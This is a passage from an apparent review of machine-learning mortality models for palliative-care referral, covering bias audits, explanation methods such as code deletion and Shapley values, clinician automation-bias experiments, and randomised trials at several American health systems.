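One of the eight, the audit by Lu and colleagues, compared Stanford's tree model and Epic's index with doctors' expectations of death. Epic's index flagged 28 of the 105 cancer inpatients whose death within a year would not have surprised their specialist. Among these patients, it flagged only 2 of the 22 recorded as Hispanic or Latino with race "Other", and none of the 13 men in that group. In primary care, where the auditors used a lower threshold and asked about death within two years, the index flagged 13 of the 16 patients over 90 whose death would not have surprised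 their doctor, but only 2 of the 25 aged 61 to 80.

The ethnic gap deserves further investigation, but the numbers are small and some patients appear more than once because they returned to hospital. The specialists' expectations are also an unreliable standard. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such judgements identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who later died. The hospital wanted to know who would benefit from planning their care, and a specialist's expectation of death is only a proxy for that. If the specialists underestimated need in one group, the audit could have missed a serious bias affecting that group.

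Zaidi and colleagues also describe two audits from 2025. Colacci and colleagues compared a model's sensitivity and specificity by age, sex, homelessness, and the wealth and racial make-up of patients' neighbourhoods. Frechman and colleagues reported results by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and applied two formal standards of fairness. Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same sensitivity in every group. Equalized odds also requires the same false-alarm rate. These checks can show that a model predicts its target badly for people who rarely see a doctor. But both standards count errors against the recorded outcome. If doctors seldom refer Spanish-speaking patients, a model trained on referrals could satisfy both standards and still put those patients at the bottom of the list. The program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed a check of its calibration by race if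 the auditors had compared its predictions with costs.

Zaidi and colleagues cite a study by Khayal and colleagues that found racial disparities in hospice use across 362 hospitals. A model trained to predict hospice use there would learn those disparities, and an audit based on the same records would not flag them as errors.

Finding this kind of bias requires an independent measure of need, at least for a sample of patients. That takes more work than a standard audit, which itself took Stanford 115 person-hours over 8 to 10 months. Poor demographic records and lack of access to data were the most common obstacles. All ten clinicians who saw the results said that performance in subgroups would affect whether they used a model.

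### Measuring need more directly

One alternative is to ask clinicians about need itself and train a model on their answers. Meffert and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of hospital patients in need of palliative care*, asked treating physicians at discharge whether each patient had palliative needs. From 39,849 patients they built a six-factor logistic regression that a hospital could apply at admission. Because physicians answer for every patient, the label doesn't depend on whether they remembered to make a referral, but it still depends on what they recognise as a need. A hospital could reduce this problem by having palliative specialists assess a random sample of patients in person. A few hundred such assessments would be too few to train a large neural network, but enough to test one or to fit a small readable model.

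Patients can also report their own symptoms, but it matters whether a model uses those reports as inputs or predicts them. *Development and Validation of a Prognostic Survival Model With Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes a survival model based on 255,494 people with cancer, with inputs that include pain, appetite and well-being. Moderate to high pain raises a patient's predicted risk of death. Because the model predicts survival, pain counts only as far as it helps to predict death, and agonising pain that doesn't shorten life would add nothing to the score. A model designed to find suffering would need to predict pain itself.

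Such models exist, and 20 of the 121 studies in the review by Zaidi and colleagues dealt mainly with symptoms or with grouping patients by their needs. Some predicted delirium or pain, and others searched clinical notes for signs of severe symptoms, social distress or spiritual pain. However, notes contain only what a clinician asked about and wrote down, and questionnaires miss people who are too ill to fill them in or can't read the language. A developer who treats a blank form as meaning no pain would again mismeasure need, this time among some of the sickest patients.

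A hospital can also use criteria that experts have agreed on instead of a learned target, as the guideline-based score in Tennessee does. Experts can include severe symptoms whether or not they predict death, and a clinician can see why a patient qualifies. But someone has to decide how many points to give uncontrolled pain compared with a second hospital admission, and no dataset can settle that. Criteria also depend on what is in the record, so a rule about pain will miss a patient whose pain nobody recorded.

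Even a perfect measure of need might not identify the patients whom a visit would help most. For that, a hospital would want to know

benefit = P(good outcome | record, visit) − P(good outcome | record, no visit)

A patient in the last hours of life may have great needs, but it may be too late to discuss where he wants to die. Another patient's moderate pain might disappear with a simple change of medication. As the radiotherapy example showed, a high risk of death can come with a large or small benefit from treatment. The two probabilities, with and without a visit, are also hard to learn from ordinary records, because each patient's record shows only one of the two outcomes, and patients who get visits differ from those who don't. Randomised trials can provide the comparison, though they need many patients to show who gains most.

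A hospital would still have to decide whether to favour the patients who would gain most or those who are suffering most. Ranking by benefit could repeatedly pass over people whose suffering is hard to relieve.

*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (Taseen and Ethier, 2021) compares four models that predict death. It estimates how much alerts from each would increase discussions of goals of care among hospital patients near the end of life. This measure is closer than accuracy to what clinicians are trying to achieve, because even an accurate alert gains nothing if the patient has already had the discussion. But a discussion is also a proxy, since a doctor can record one that she rushed through or that left the patient more frightened. A hospital that counted discussions would therefore also need to ask some of the patients whether they had helped.

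## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

Even a model trained on a good measure of need will misjudge some patients, and the clinician who receives the flag may be the last person able to stop the mistake. Developers of opaque models often add a post-hoc explanation, such as a few lines under each name on Harman's list showing which entries in the record raised the score. Researchers have tested whether these explanations help clinicians notice wrong predictions, with mostly discouraging results.

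### Deleting one code at a time

Avati and colleagues explain a score by changing the patient's record and running the network again. Their program deletes every occurrence of one code and measures how far the predicted probability of death falls:

influence of a code = f(record) − f(record without the code)

Here f is the network's output. The program does this for every code in the record, then sets the patient's age to zero and switches the recorded sex to see how much age and sex matter. It lists the five most influential items in each category, such as diagnoses, procedures and medications. A later version of the method measures the fall in the log probability, which leaves the order of the codes unchanged.

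For the 81-year-old man with a score of 0.946, the most influential code was his history of bladder cancer, at 0.0051. Without it, his score would still have been about 0.941. His history of prostate cancer had an influence of 0.0019 and his age 0.0010. All 15 influences on his list add up to less than 0.02, so a doctor who wanted to know why his risk was so high would learn only that no single item made much difference.

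Overlapping codes can produce a list like this. Suppose another patient has codes for heart failure and for a diuretic, a drug that doctors often prescribe for it, and the network gives these scores:

| Codes left in the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure and diuretic | 0.80 |
| Heart failure only | 0.79 |
| Diuretic only | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Deleting the heart failure code lowers the score by 0.02 and deleting the diuretic code lowers it by 0.01, but deleting both lowers it by 0.50. The network can detect the illness from either code, so deleting them one at a time makes both look trivial. The 81-year-old's record probably contained many such overlaps.

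A code can also influence the score without representing a cause of death. Removing the diuretic from this patient's record lowers his score slightly, but taking him off the drug could kill him. The method measures how changing the record affects the score, which may have little to do with how changing the treatment would affect the patient.

Avati and colleagues also publish the list of most influential items for a patient who scored 0.909 but did not die within the year. The number of scan visits ranked first, at 0.2239, ahead of cancer that had spread to the liver (0.1299) and rectal cancer (0.1254). Doctors order more scans for patients they are worried about, so the number of visits can help predict death even though scans don't cause it. The list also includes loratadine, an allergy drug, at 0.0247. A doctor can't tell from the list whether the network learned a chance pattern or the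 drug is a sign of something else about the patient's treatment.

She would probably still find the list convincing because it includes cancer that has spread. The model may also have made no mistake, since about nine in every 100 patients with a true 91% risk of death survive.

The lists that explain the Stanford network's scores leave out any item that lowers the score. If the network had learned that asthma protects patients, as the Pittsburgh models did, deleting the asthma code would raise the score, so the code would not appear on the list. Avati and colleagues designed the method to explain high scores and were less interested in why a patient gets a low one. A palliative-care team that sees explanations only for flagged patients therefore gets no help finding patients the model missed.

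### Shapley values

Another common method uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. Here, the players are the inputs to a prediction. The method calculates how much adding each input changes the score, and averages this over every order in which the inputs could be added.

In the heart-failure example, adding the heart-failure code first raises the score from 0.30 to 0.79, a gain of 0.49. Adding it after the diuretic raises the score from 0.78 to 0.80, a gain of 0.02. The average gain is 0.255 for the heart-failure code and, by the same calculation, 0.245 for the diuretic, which together make up the full increase of 0.50. Neither code looks trivial any more, but the diuretic gets almost half the credit even though the danger to the patient comes from the heart failure.

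*Towards proactive palliative care in oncology* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to explain a boosted-tree model that predicts death within a year among cancer patients in Singapore. A chart for one patient starts from the average prediction for all patients and shows how each input raises or lowers it. For a 76-year-old man with lung cancer, the model predicted a 31.6% risk 23 days after his diagnosis, and he lived for at least another year. At 505 days after diagnosis, it predicted a 75.2% risk, and he died within a year. By day 505, he had received four cancer drugs, and the ratio of two types of white blood cell had risen from 1.46 to 6.41.

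Zhuang and colleagues included the number of drugs as an input because patients who move on to another treatment tend to have a worse prognosis. An oncologist would understand this, but someone else might conclude that the drugs were shortening the patient's life. Specialists helped choose the inputs so that the explanations would match what clinicians already know, which makes them easier to follow than explanations based on a count of scan visits. The researchers hope this will encourage clinicians to adopt the model, but a familiar explanation may not help clinicians notice when the model is wrong.

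### Reassurance and faithfulness

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations of this kind can reassure clinicians without correctly describing what produced the prediction. Babic and colleagues made a similar argument that year, and Rudin's objection to imitations of opaque models is closely related.

Stanford's method is faithful in a narrow sense, because deleting a code lowers the score by the reported amount. But the deletion can create a record unlike any real patient's, such as one that shows chemotherapy but no cancer. The training data contained few if any such records, so the network's score may mean very little. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, asks developers for evidence that their explanations are faithful, because a plausible but wrong explanation misleads people when trust matters most.

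Defenders can reply that even an incomplete explanation can expose a wrong code or give an early sign of drift. If scan visits keep appearing at the top of the lists, engineers might also check whether the network is measuring doctors' habits more than patients' illnesses.

Explanations may also persuade a busy doctor to take a flag seriously. Ravi Parikh, a researcher on the Pennsylvania trial, says in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that some doctors doubted the tool because it flagged patients they did not consider high-risk. He thinks clinicians need to know why an algorithm makes a prediction before they will trust it.

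Trusting a model's flag more helps patients when the flag is right but harms them when it is wrong. An explanation helps a doctor distinguish right flags from wrong ones only if the wrong ones tend to come with less convincing explanations. In Stanford's two published examples, the wrong prediction had the more convincing explanation. The patient who survived had metastatic cancer near the top of the list, while the patient who died had a list of items with tiny influences. Two patients can't establish a general pattern, but they show that a doctor can't assume a prediction is correct because its explanation is convincing.

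### When clinicians see a biased model

In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They gave clinicians predictions from models they had deliberately biased, and gave some of the clinicians explanations that showed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read real cases of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

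AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes a study of clinicians in 13 American states, each of whom saw six cases with a model's prediction. In three of the six, the model was biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned half of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heat maps that coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most affected the prediction. For the model biased by age, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density outside the lungs, which have no bearing on pneumonia.

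| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | about −9 |

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without a model and about 62% of the time with biased models. Accuracy was about two points higher when the biased models came with explanations, based on the figure in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The University of Michigan reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recover from the drop, while a later paper by Parikh and colleagues describes a modest improvement. Even if the improvement is real, clinicians with explanations still did much worse than they would have with no model.

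This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The clinicians had the X-ray and the patient's history, and those given explanations could also see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A coloured patch marks where the model detected something, but the clinician has to work out what it detected and whether that matters.

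A list of codes is easier to read than a heat map, so the experiment doesn't show that Harman would have missed a brain-tumour code. But a list might be worse at revealing a bias like the one in the experiment. If a mortality model gave too much weight to age, the list would include "age 81", and a doctor would probably see nothing wrong with that.

### Newer experiments

In an experiment on brain scans, explanations added little to accurate predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. Because everyone saw the conditions in the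 same order, some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In the one it rated most rigorous, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change to get a different prediction, reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than the others. All three ratings can rise even when the prediction is wrong.

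*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. A clinician who followed the advice without reading the explanation would have done very well. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice, and the researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have a different effect.

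A better test is to keep the model's advice the same and replace the explanation with nonsense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the reasons for each recommended insulin dose so that inputs no longer matched their contributions, did not tell the clinicians, and measured their accuracy and confidence. If the shuffled reasons reassure clinicians as much as the real ones do, the reasons are not helping them judge the advice. Ten cases are too few to settle this, but researchers could run the same test on a mortality list by swapping the reasons between patients.

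### Oncologists and an accurate prediction

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) studied 51 American oncologists who treat lung cancer. The oncologists read descriptions of three invented patients with advanced disease, estimated how long each would live, and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss advance care planning. They then saw a prediction said to come from a black-box algorithm and answered again.

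The researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark, which they took from a published prognostic index and adjusted on the advice of lung-cancer specialists. Accuracy rose 20.9 points, from 54.9% to 75.8%. The gain was 27.4 points when the oncologists saw the prediction as a range in months, such as 18 to 24, 2 points when they saw only whether the patient's prognosis was good, intermediate or poor compared with their other patients, and 33.4 points when they saw both.

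The researchers did not use a real algorithm. They built each predicted range around the same benchmark they used to mark the answers, so an oncologist who copied the prediction was bound to be accurate. The gain in accuracy therefore reflects how willing the oncologists were to accept a prediction, not whether they could spot a bad one. Some resisted predictions that were correct by the study's own standard. Nearly one in five answers given after seeing only a range in months still fell outside the accurate band.

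Better estimates hardly changed what the oncologists recommended. They recommended palliative care in 69.9% of cases before seeing the prediction, and only 0.7% of these recommendations changed afterwards. Similarly, 1.3% of their recommendations on advance care planning changed. In the case with the worst prognosis, 94.1% had already recommended palliative care, so there was little room for an increase. In the case with the best prognosis, only 43.1% had, but the predicted survival of 30 to 40 months gave them no new reason to refer the patient soon. Guidelines recommend palliative care for all three patients, whatever their prognosis.

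Parikh and colleagues conclude that predictions without explanations are unlikely to achieve much, and recommend making explainability a priority. Their experiment can't support this, because none of the oncologists saw an explanation. They also suggest other reasons for the result, including that the oncologists stuck to their first decision or were considering limits on time and staff. Explaining the score would not remove either obstacle. Testing the recommendation would require another group who saw the same predictions with explanations, and some wrong predictions in both groups to see who noticed the errors.

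The clinicians in Jabbour's study followed bad advice, while the oncologists in Parikh's accepted good advice about survival but did not change their plans. The tasks differ, since a diagnosis has a right answer and a referral depends on much besides prognosis. Clinicians can also rely on a model too little. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which radiologists gave their own intuition too much weight even when the AI was accurate. They also cite an experiment with 140 radiologists in which the effect of AI advice varied from person to person, and experience did not explain the variation. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior doctors will catch model errors that junior doctors miss.

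### What clinicians ask for

In interviews about mortality tools, clinicians ask for evidence of accuracy at least as much as for the reasons behind a score. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025), in *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, interviewed 19 oncologists, nurses, nurse practitioners and social workers in New York about a model that predicts death from advanced cancer within six months. The hospital had not yet introduced it. The clinicians wanted to know how accurate and reliable the model was, what data it used and how its developers had built it. One oncologist wanted to see its accuracy before changing any decisions. Several wondered how it would keep up with new cancer treatments.

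They also warned against relying on it too much. A nurse practitioner expected only a number from the machine and thought clinicians should add their own judgement and the rest of the clinical picture. Others worried about distressing patients who did not want to hear a prognosis. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that teaching clinicians which variables matter most could increase their trust in the model, but the experiment with biased models shows why more trust is not always desirable.

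Other interviews raise concerns that explaining a score would not resolve. Ahmad and colleagues (2025) interviewed palliative-care professionals in England, who welcomed AI for identifying patients' needs but worried about data governance, confidentiality and consent. Tyskbo and Nygren (2024) found that mortality algorithms create new uncertainties for clinicians about what they know, what they should do and what is ethical. A list of the codes that most influenced a score might reduce uncertainty about what they know, but a doctor who knows why a score is high can still be unsure whether to raise the subject of dying.

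*Artificial Intelligence in Exercise Prescription in Palliative Care* reports similar findings from a survey on a related use of AI. Of 72 professionals, 62 named keeping care humane as an ethical concern, and only 14 named explainability. They were considering exercise programmes and might have answered differently about predictions of death. Interviews and surveys also record only what clinicians believe would help them, so an experiment is needed to show whether it does.

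### What a clinician can check without the drivers

The table shows what a doctor can check by reading the chart and talking to the patient, and what a list of the factors behind the model's prediction would add.

| Possible problem | Chart and bedside | List of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis code is wrong | Can reveal it | Can point to the code |
| The patient already has palliative care | Can reveal it | Little help |
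| The patient is very ill but comfortable | Can reveal it | No help |
| The predicted risk is too high | Only a rough check | Helps if an input is clearly wrong |
| The model scores a whole group too low | Cannot reveal it | Cannot reveal it from flagged patients |

The drivers would help most with the wrong code, because they could save time or point to an entry the doctor might have skipped. They would help little with the problems in the next two rows, which concern need rather than the risk of death.

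Some evidence suggests that clinicians use this kind of knowledge. *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* describes a survey in which 15 clinicians considered 171 patients whom an algorithm had marked as high-risk. They judged 100 of them suitable for a conversation in the coming week about goals and preferences. The average predicted risk was 67% for those patients and 64% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians were therefore making a distinction that the score did not capture, and an explanation of the score would have helped them little in deciding which patients were suitable.

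The doctors may also have misjudged some cases. A doctor can reject a flag because the patient is well or because the conversation would be hard, and the survey results can't show which. *Recognising dying* reports that in the Palliative Connect study, where a mortality model triggered palliative-care consultations, the patients' own teams accepted only 57% of them. Doctors do overrule models, but a refusal is not evidence that they have found an error. Asking them to record a reason, such as "already seen by palliative care" or "wrong diagnosis in record", would let the hospital check whether they had.

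A doctor can guard against automation bias by deciding what the patient needs before she looks at the score. This is difficult with a list like Harman's, because she already knows that everyone on it has a high predicted risk. The team could mix in charts of unflagged patients and hide the scores until she has written down her opinion. She would then have to find her reasons in the chart. For the Stanford patient who scored 0.909, she would have found the rectal cancer and its spread to the liver, and could have gone to ask about pain. She would not have needed to know that the score was also based on 19 scan visits and an allergy drug.

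## What trials of deployed models have shown

A hospital can check whether doctors agree with a model by having them write down their opinions before they see its score. To learn whether the model helps patients, the hospital also needs to know what would have happened without it, which is why London wants prospective trials. Such studies are still rare. *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* covers 57 studies, of which 12 developed or tested machine-learning models and only two used them prospectively in clinics. But several American health systems have run randomised trials, and in most of them clinicians referred more patients or recorded more conversations when a program prompted them. There is much less evidence that patients were better off.

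### Lists and text messages in Pennsylvania

The Pennsylvania trial took place in nine cancer clinics and used lists of high-risk patients, text reminders and e-mailed peer comparisons. *Oncologist phenotypes and associations with response to a machine learning-based intervention* describes the trial's mortality model as a gradient-boosted algorithm, the same type as Stanford's current model. The trial model uses demographic details, other illnesses, laboratory results and some heart-tracing data. Clinicians could tick a box to stop the text reminder about a particular patient.

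Manz and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the programme but starts at a randomly chosen time. For the first four weeks no clinic had it. Two more groups of clinics then started every four weeks until all eight groups were using it. The researchers could compare each clinic with its own past and with clinics that had not started yet. The model also ran in the waiting clinics without showing clinicians its predictions, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged.

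The waiting clinics had some help. All 78 clinicians had trained in holding serious illness conversations, and for about a year they had received weekly e-mails showing how many conversations they and their peers had recorded. The trial therefore tested a more elaborate form of peer comparison, plus the list and the texts, against a basic form.

Manz and colleagues found that, over 40 weeks, clinicians recorded a conversation at 13.5% of flagged patients' visits with the programme and 3.4% without it. The rate with the programme had been 15.2% in the first 16 weeks, so the increase lasted. Among patients who died, the share with a recorded conversation rose from 19.5% to 31.4%, though most still had none.

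Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% (24 of 231) without the programme to 7.5% (72 of 957) with it. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, it was 0.25, equivalent to a fall from 10.4% to about 3%. Such a large change makes the result less secure, because it depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right. By week 17 every clinic had the programme, so for the remaining 24 weeks there was no clinic without it to compare with. The last of those weeks fell in March and April 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting cancer care.

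If the flags caused the fall in late treatment, the fall should be clearest among flagged patients. In that group, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and the adjusted difference could have been due to chance.

Among patients who died, hospice use stayed at about 60%, intensive-care admission in the last month of life at about 16%, and death in hospital at about 12%. Among flagged patients who died, 15.5% went to intensive care without the programme and 17.2% with it, which is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears that doctors will stop treating flagged patients. These figures leave out flagged patients who survived, and they don't measure whether each admission was right for the patient.

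*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of two additions to this programme. By then the Pennsylvania cancer centre used the text reminders routinely, so the clinicians of all 4,450 patients in the trial received them. The researchers randomly assigned some teams of clinicians to get weekly peer comparisons as well, and some patients to get a three-question survey before their visit, meant to prepare them for the conversation.

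| What the team and patient received | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Text reminders only | 11.2% |
| Texts and peer comparison | 11.5% |
| Texts and patient survey | 11.5% |
| Texts, peer comparison and survey | 14.1% |

Neither addition helped on its own. Together they may have helped a little, but the result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had split their analysis at day 50 because the differences appeared then. Referrals to palliative care stayed at about 8% in every group, and aggressive treatment near death did not differ significantly. These percentages count patients over six months, whereas the earlier trial counted visits, so the 11.2% does not mean that the original programme had become less effective.

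### Specialists who read the chart first

Mayo Clinic had a palliative-care specialist review its model's results before any suggestion went to the treating doctor. The model, trained on past consultations, scored hospital patients from 0 to 100. According to the protocol by Wilson and colleagues, an operator would e-mail the palliative team a list of the 12 highest-scoring eligible patients each weekday, a number chosen to match the team's capacity. The e-mail would give each patient's hospital unit, score and the factors behind it. A specialist would then decide which patients needed a consultation and, if their unit had started the programme, suggest one to the treating team.

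*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) reports results from 12 nursing units at two hospitals. Patients on units with the tool had palliative care consultations at 1.44 times the usual rate (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.92). The analysis included 1,717 of the 2,544 patients in the two groups. Excluding the other third could bias the comparison if the reasons for exclusion differed between the groups.

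The odds of returning to hospital were also lower, by 25% within 60 days and 28% within 90. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and the protocol had planned to count readmissions within 30 days. A 25% fall in the odds is smaller than a 25% fall in readmissions. If 40% of patients would normally return, a 25% fall in the odds reduces that to about 33%, which is one-sixth fewer readmissions.

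In May 2026 Mayo Clinic announced the tool it had developed with Bayesian Health, and said the trial of an earlier version had shown a 25% reduction in 60-day readmissions. It also claimed "improved patient quality of life", but the trial's protocol listed no measure of quality of life, and the researchers planned to collect no extra data from patients. Mayo states that it has a financial interest in the technology. The new product learns continuously from clinicians' feedback and local patients, so it may come to behave differently from the version in the trial.

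Mayo's primary-care trial shows where patients drop out between a score and a visit. Under the protocol in *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, the specialists who reviewed the weekly list of 40 wrote to the family doctor about suitable patients, but only in clinics that had started the programme. From July 2020 to May 2021, the model scored about 118,000 patients, with these results:

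| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Put forward for a specialist's review | 934 |
| Judged suitable at least once, in either group | 230 |
| Family doctor received a message | 142 |
| Family doctor ordered a consultation | 72 |
| Patient completed it during the trial | 37 |

The model had ranked patients very well in development, but the specialists accepted only 18% of the cases it presented. Some of the rejected patients were in hospital or had symptoms their own doctors were already managing. Ranking 118,000 mostly healthy people is also much easier than telling which of the sickest 40 need a specialist that week.

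Family doctors ordered consultations sooner with the programme. It took about 43 days for one patient in every thousand to have an order, compared with 64 days without the programme. For completed consultations, the times were 61 and 72 days, and the researchers put the probability of a real improvement at 88%. Of the 92 family doctors who received messages, 28 answered a survey. Their most common reason for not seeking a referral was that the patient wasn't interested. A better model would not remove that obstacle, though one doctor reported that some patients accepted a referral more readily when told that an algorithm had selected them.

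### Messages to the treating doctor

In a trial at Duke University, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 hospital physicians to receive an e-mail and a page about patients whom a model had identified as at high risk of death, or to receive nothing (*Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, 2025). The messages went to the treating physicians without anyone reviewing the charts first, and recommended having a conversation about future care and recording it. Physicians who got messages recorded a conversation for 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for physicians who did not.

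When the researchers counted notes by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was 15 points higher for the notified doctors but only 10 points higher for all clinicians, so about a third of the extra notes may have replaced ones a colleague would have written. With only 314 patients, the trial can't settle this, since the result for all clinicians is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds.

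A less rigorous study in St Louis produced a much larger figure. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared patients before and after a hospital began alerting doctors to a high risk of death within 30 days. Relative to matched controls, patients became five times as likely to have a recorded discussion of their goals before leaving hospital. The hospital did not assign the alerts at random, so other changes there could explain part of the increase.

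All these studies count the conversations that clinicians record. A doctor prompted to record a conversation may simply start recording ones she was already having. This risk was especially high in the Pennsylvania trial because it counted only notes on a particular template, and its e-mails showed clinicians how their counts compared with their colleagues'. Better records are useful because a doctor in the emergency department can read them, but they are less valuable than new conversations.

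### A points score with default orders in Tennessee

The largest change in referrals came from a program whose scoring rules people can read. Parikh and colleagues studied it in Tennessee, in patients with advanced lung cancer or cancers of the digestive system other than bowel cancer. The program used a guideline-based score, on which patients with stage IV cancer qualified with one point and patients with stage III cancer with two. The score also helped decide how urgently to schedule the visit.

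Before any message went out, a member of the research staff checked the chart and removed patients whose scores included a risk factor the program had recorded by mistake. Checking the inputs is enough to verify a points score, but not the output of a neural network.

The researchers randomly assigned seven clinics to the programme and eight to usual care. In the programme clinics, a referral and a nurse's call were the default, and clinicians who opted out were asked to give a reason. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the 296 patients in the programme clinics had seen a palliative-care specialist, compared with 8.3% of the 266 in the usual-care clinics.

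In the Tennessee trial, clinicians let the referral stand for 89.5% of patients. This is only weak evidence that they agreed with it, because the referral also stood if a clinician never opened the message. In Mayo's primary-care trial, a referral needed a specialist's active approval, and specialists turned down most of the cases. The patients were very different, since everyone in the Tennessee trial had advanced cancer, but referrals that go ahead by default will nearly always have a higher acceptance rate than those that need approval. The most common reason for opting out in Tennessee was that the patient's symptoms or general condition were not bad enough, which is a judgement about need rather than about the score.

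Among patients who died within 24 weeks, 6 of 92 (6.5%) in the programme clinics received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) in the other clinics. The difference is large, but only 20 patients received the drugs in that period, and the result was of borderline statistical significance. Survival did not differ between the groups, nor did the share of patients who entered hospice less than three days before death.

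### What changed for patients

| Trial | Design | Model | Action | Clinicians' behaviour | Patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2019–20 | Clinics start at random times; 20,506 patients | Boosted trees, death in 180 days | List, texts, peer comparison | Conversations at flagged visits: 3.4% to 13.5% | Late cancer drugs: 10.4% to 7.5%; hospice, intensive care and hospital deaths unchanged |
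| Pennsylvania, 2021–22 | Random assignment of teams and patients; 4,450 patients | Mortality model with the same 10% threshold | Texts for all; extra prompts for some | Conversations: 11.2% with texts, 14.1% with both extras | No significant change in aggressive care |
| Mayo hospitals | Units start at random times; 1,717 patients analysed | Machine learning, past consultations | Specialist review, then suggestion | Consultations at 1.44 times the usual rate | Fewer readmissions, exploratory |
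| Mayo primary care | Clinics start at random times; about 118,000 scored | Boosted trees, past consultations | Specialist review, then message | Faster orders; visits probably faster | No reports from patients |
| Duke | Random assignment of 70 physicians; 314 patients | Machine learning, death in 30 days and 6 months | E-mail and page | Notes by notified doctor: 34.7% against 19.6% | Length of stay and hospice discharge tracked |
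| Tennessee | Random assignment of 15 clinics; 562 patients | Readable points score | Default referral, nurse's call | Visits: 43.9% against 8.3% | Late cancer drugs: 6.5% against 16.1%; no gain in quality of life |

The Tennessee trial is the only one of these with patient-reported results. Over 24 weeks, patients' scores on a quality-of-life scale from 0 to 56 changed by almost the same amount in both groups. Patients in the two groups also felt equally well heard and understood by their clinicians. But only 78 patients completed the final survey, about half of those who had answered the first one, and many of the others had died or were too ill. The researchers also surveyed only programme patients who had received palliative care and compared them with a random selection of patients from the other clinics, so the comparison loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation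 provides. The programme could have had a modest benefit that the surveys did not detect.

Parikh and colleagues cite studies in which early palliative care improved quality of life, and Manz and colleagues cite one in which a guide for serious illness conversations reduced anxiety and depression among people with cancer. It is reasonable to expect more of these benefits from a model that leads to more visits and conversations, but the care may not be the same as in those studies. Patients in some of the earlier palliative-care trials had up to six visits, while those who saw a specialist in Tennessee typically had about three. A conversation that an oncologist fits in after a text message may also be shorter than one in a trial designed around the conversation.

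Guidelines treat chemotherapy in the last days of life as a sign of poor care, but some patients want it. When Takvorian and colleagues surveyed their patients, 62% of the 1,166 who replied were willing to go through "everything" for a chance of living longer. Reducing such treatment is an improvement only for patients who would have chosen to stop, and neither the Pennsylvania nor the Tennessee trial reported how many such patients there were.

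### What the model contributed

In Pennsylvania, clinicians also had more conversations with patients whom the model had not flagged. The rate at these patients' visits rose from 0.9% to 3.0%, a small increase per visit, but they had far more visits than flagged patients did. At the rates from before the programme, clinicians would have recorded about 127 conversations with flagged patients and 233 with unflagged ones. They recorded 510 and 752, or roughly 380 and 520 more, so more than half of the increase came from visits for which clinicians had received no prompt. Some of both increases may reflect a general trend, because the effects were smaller after adjustment for time and clinic.

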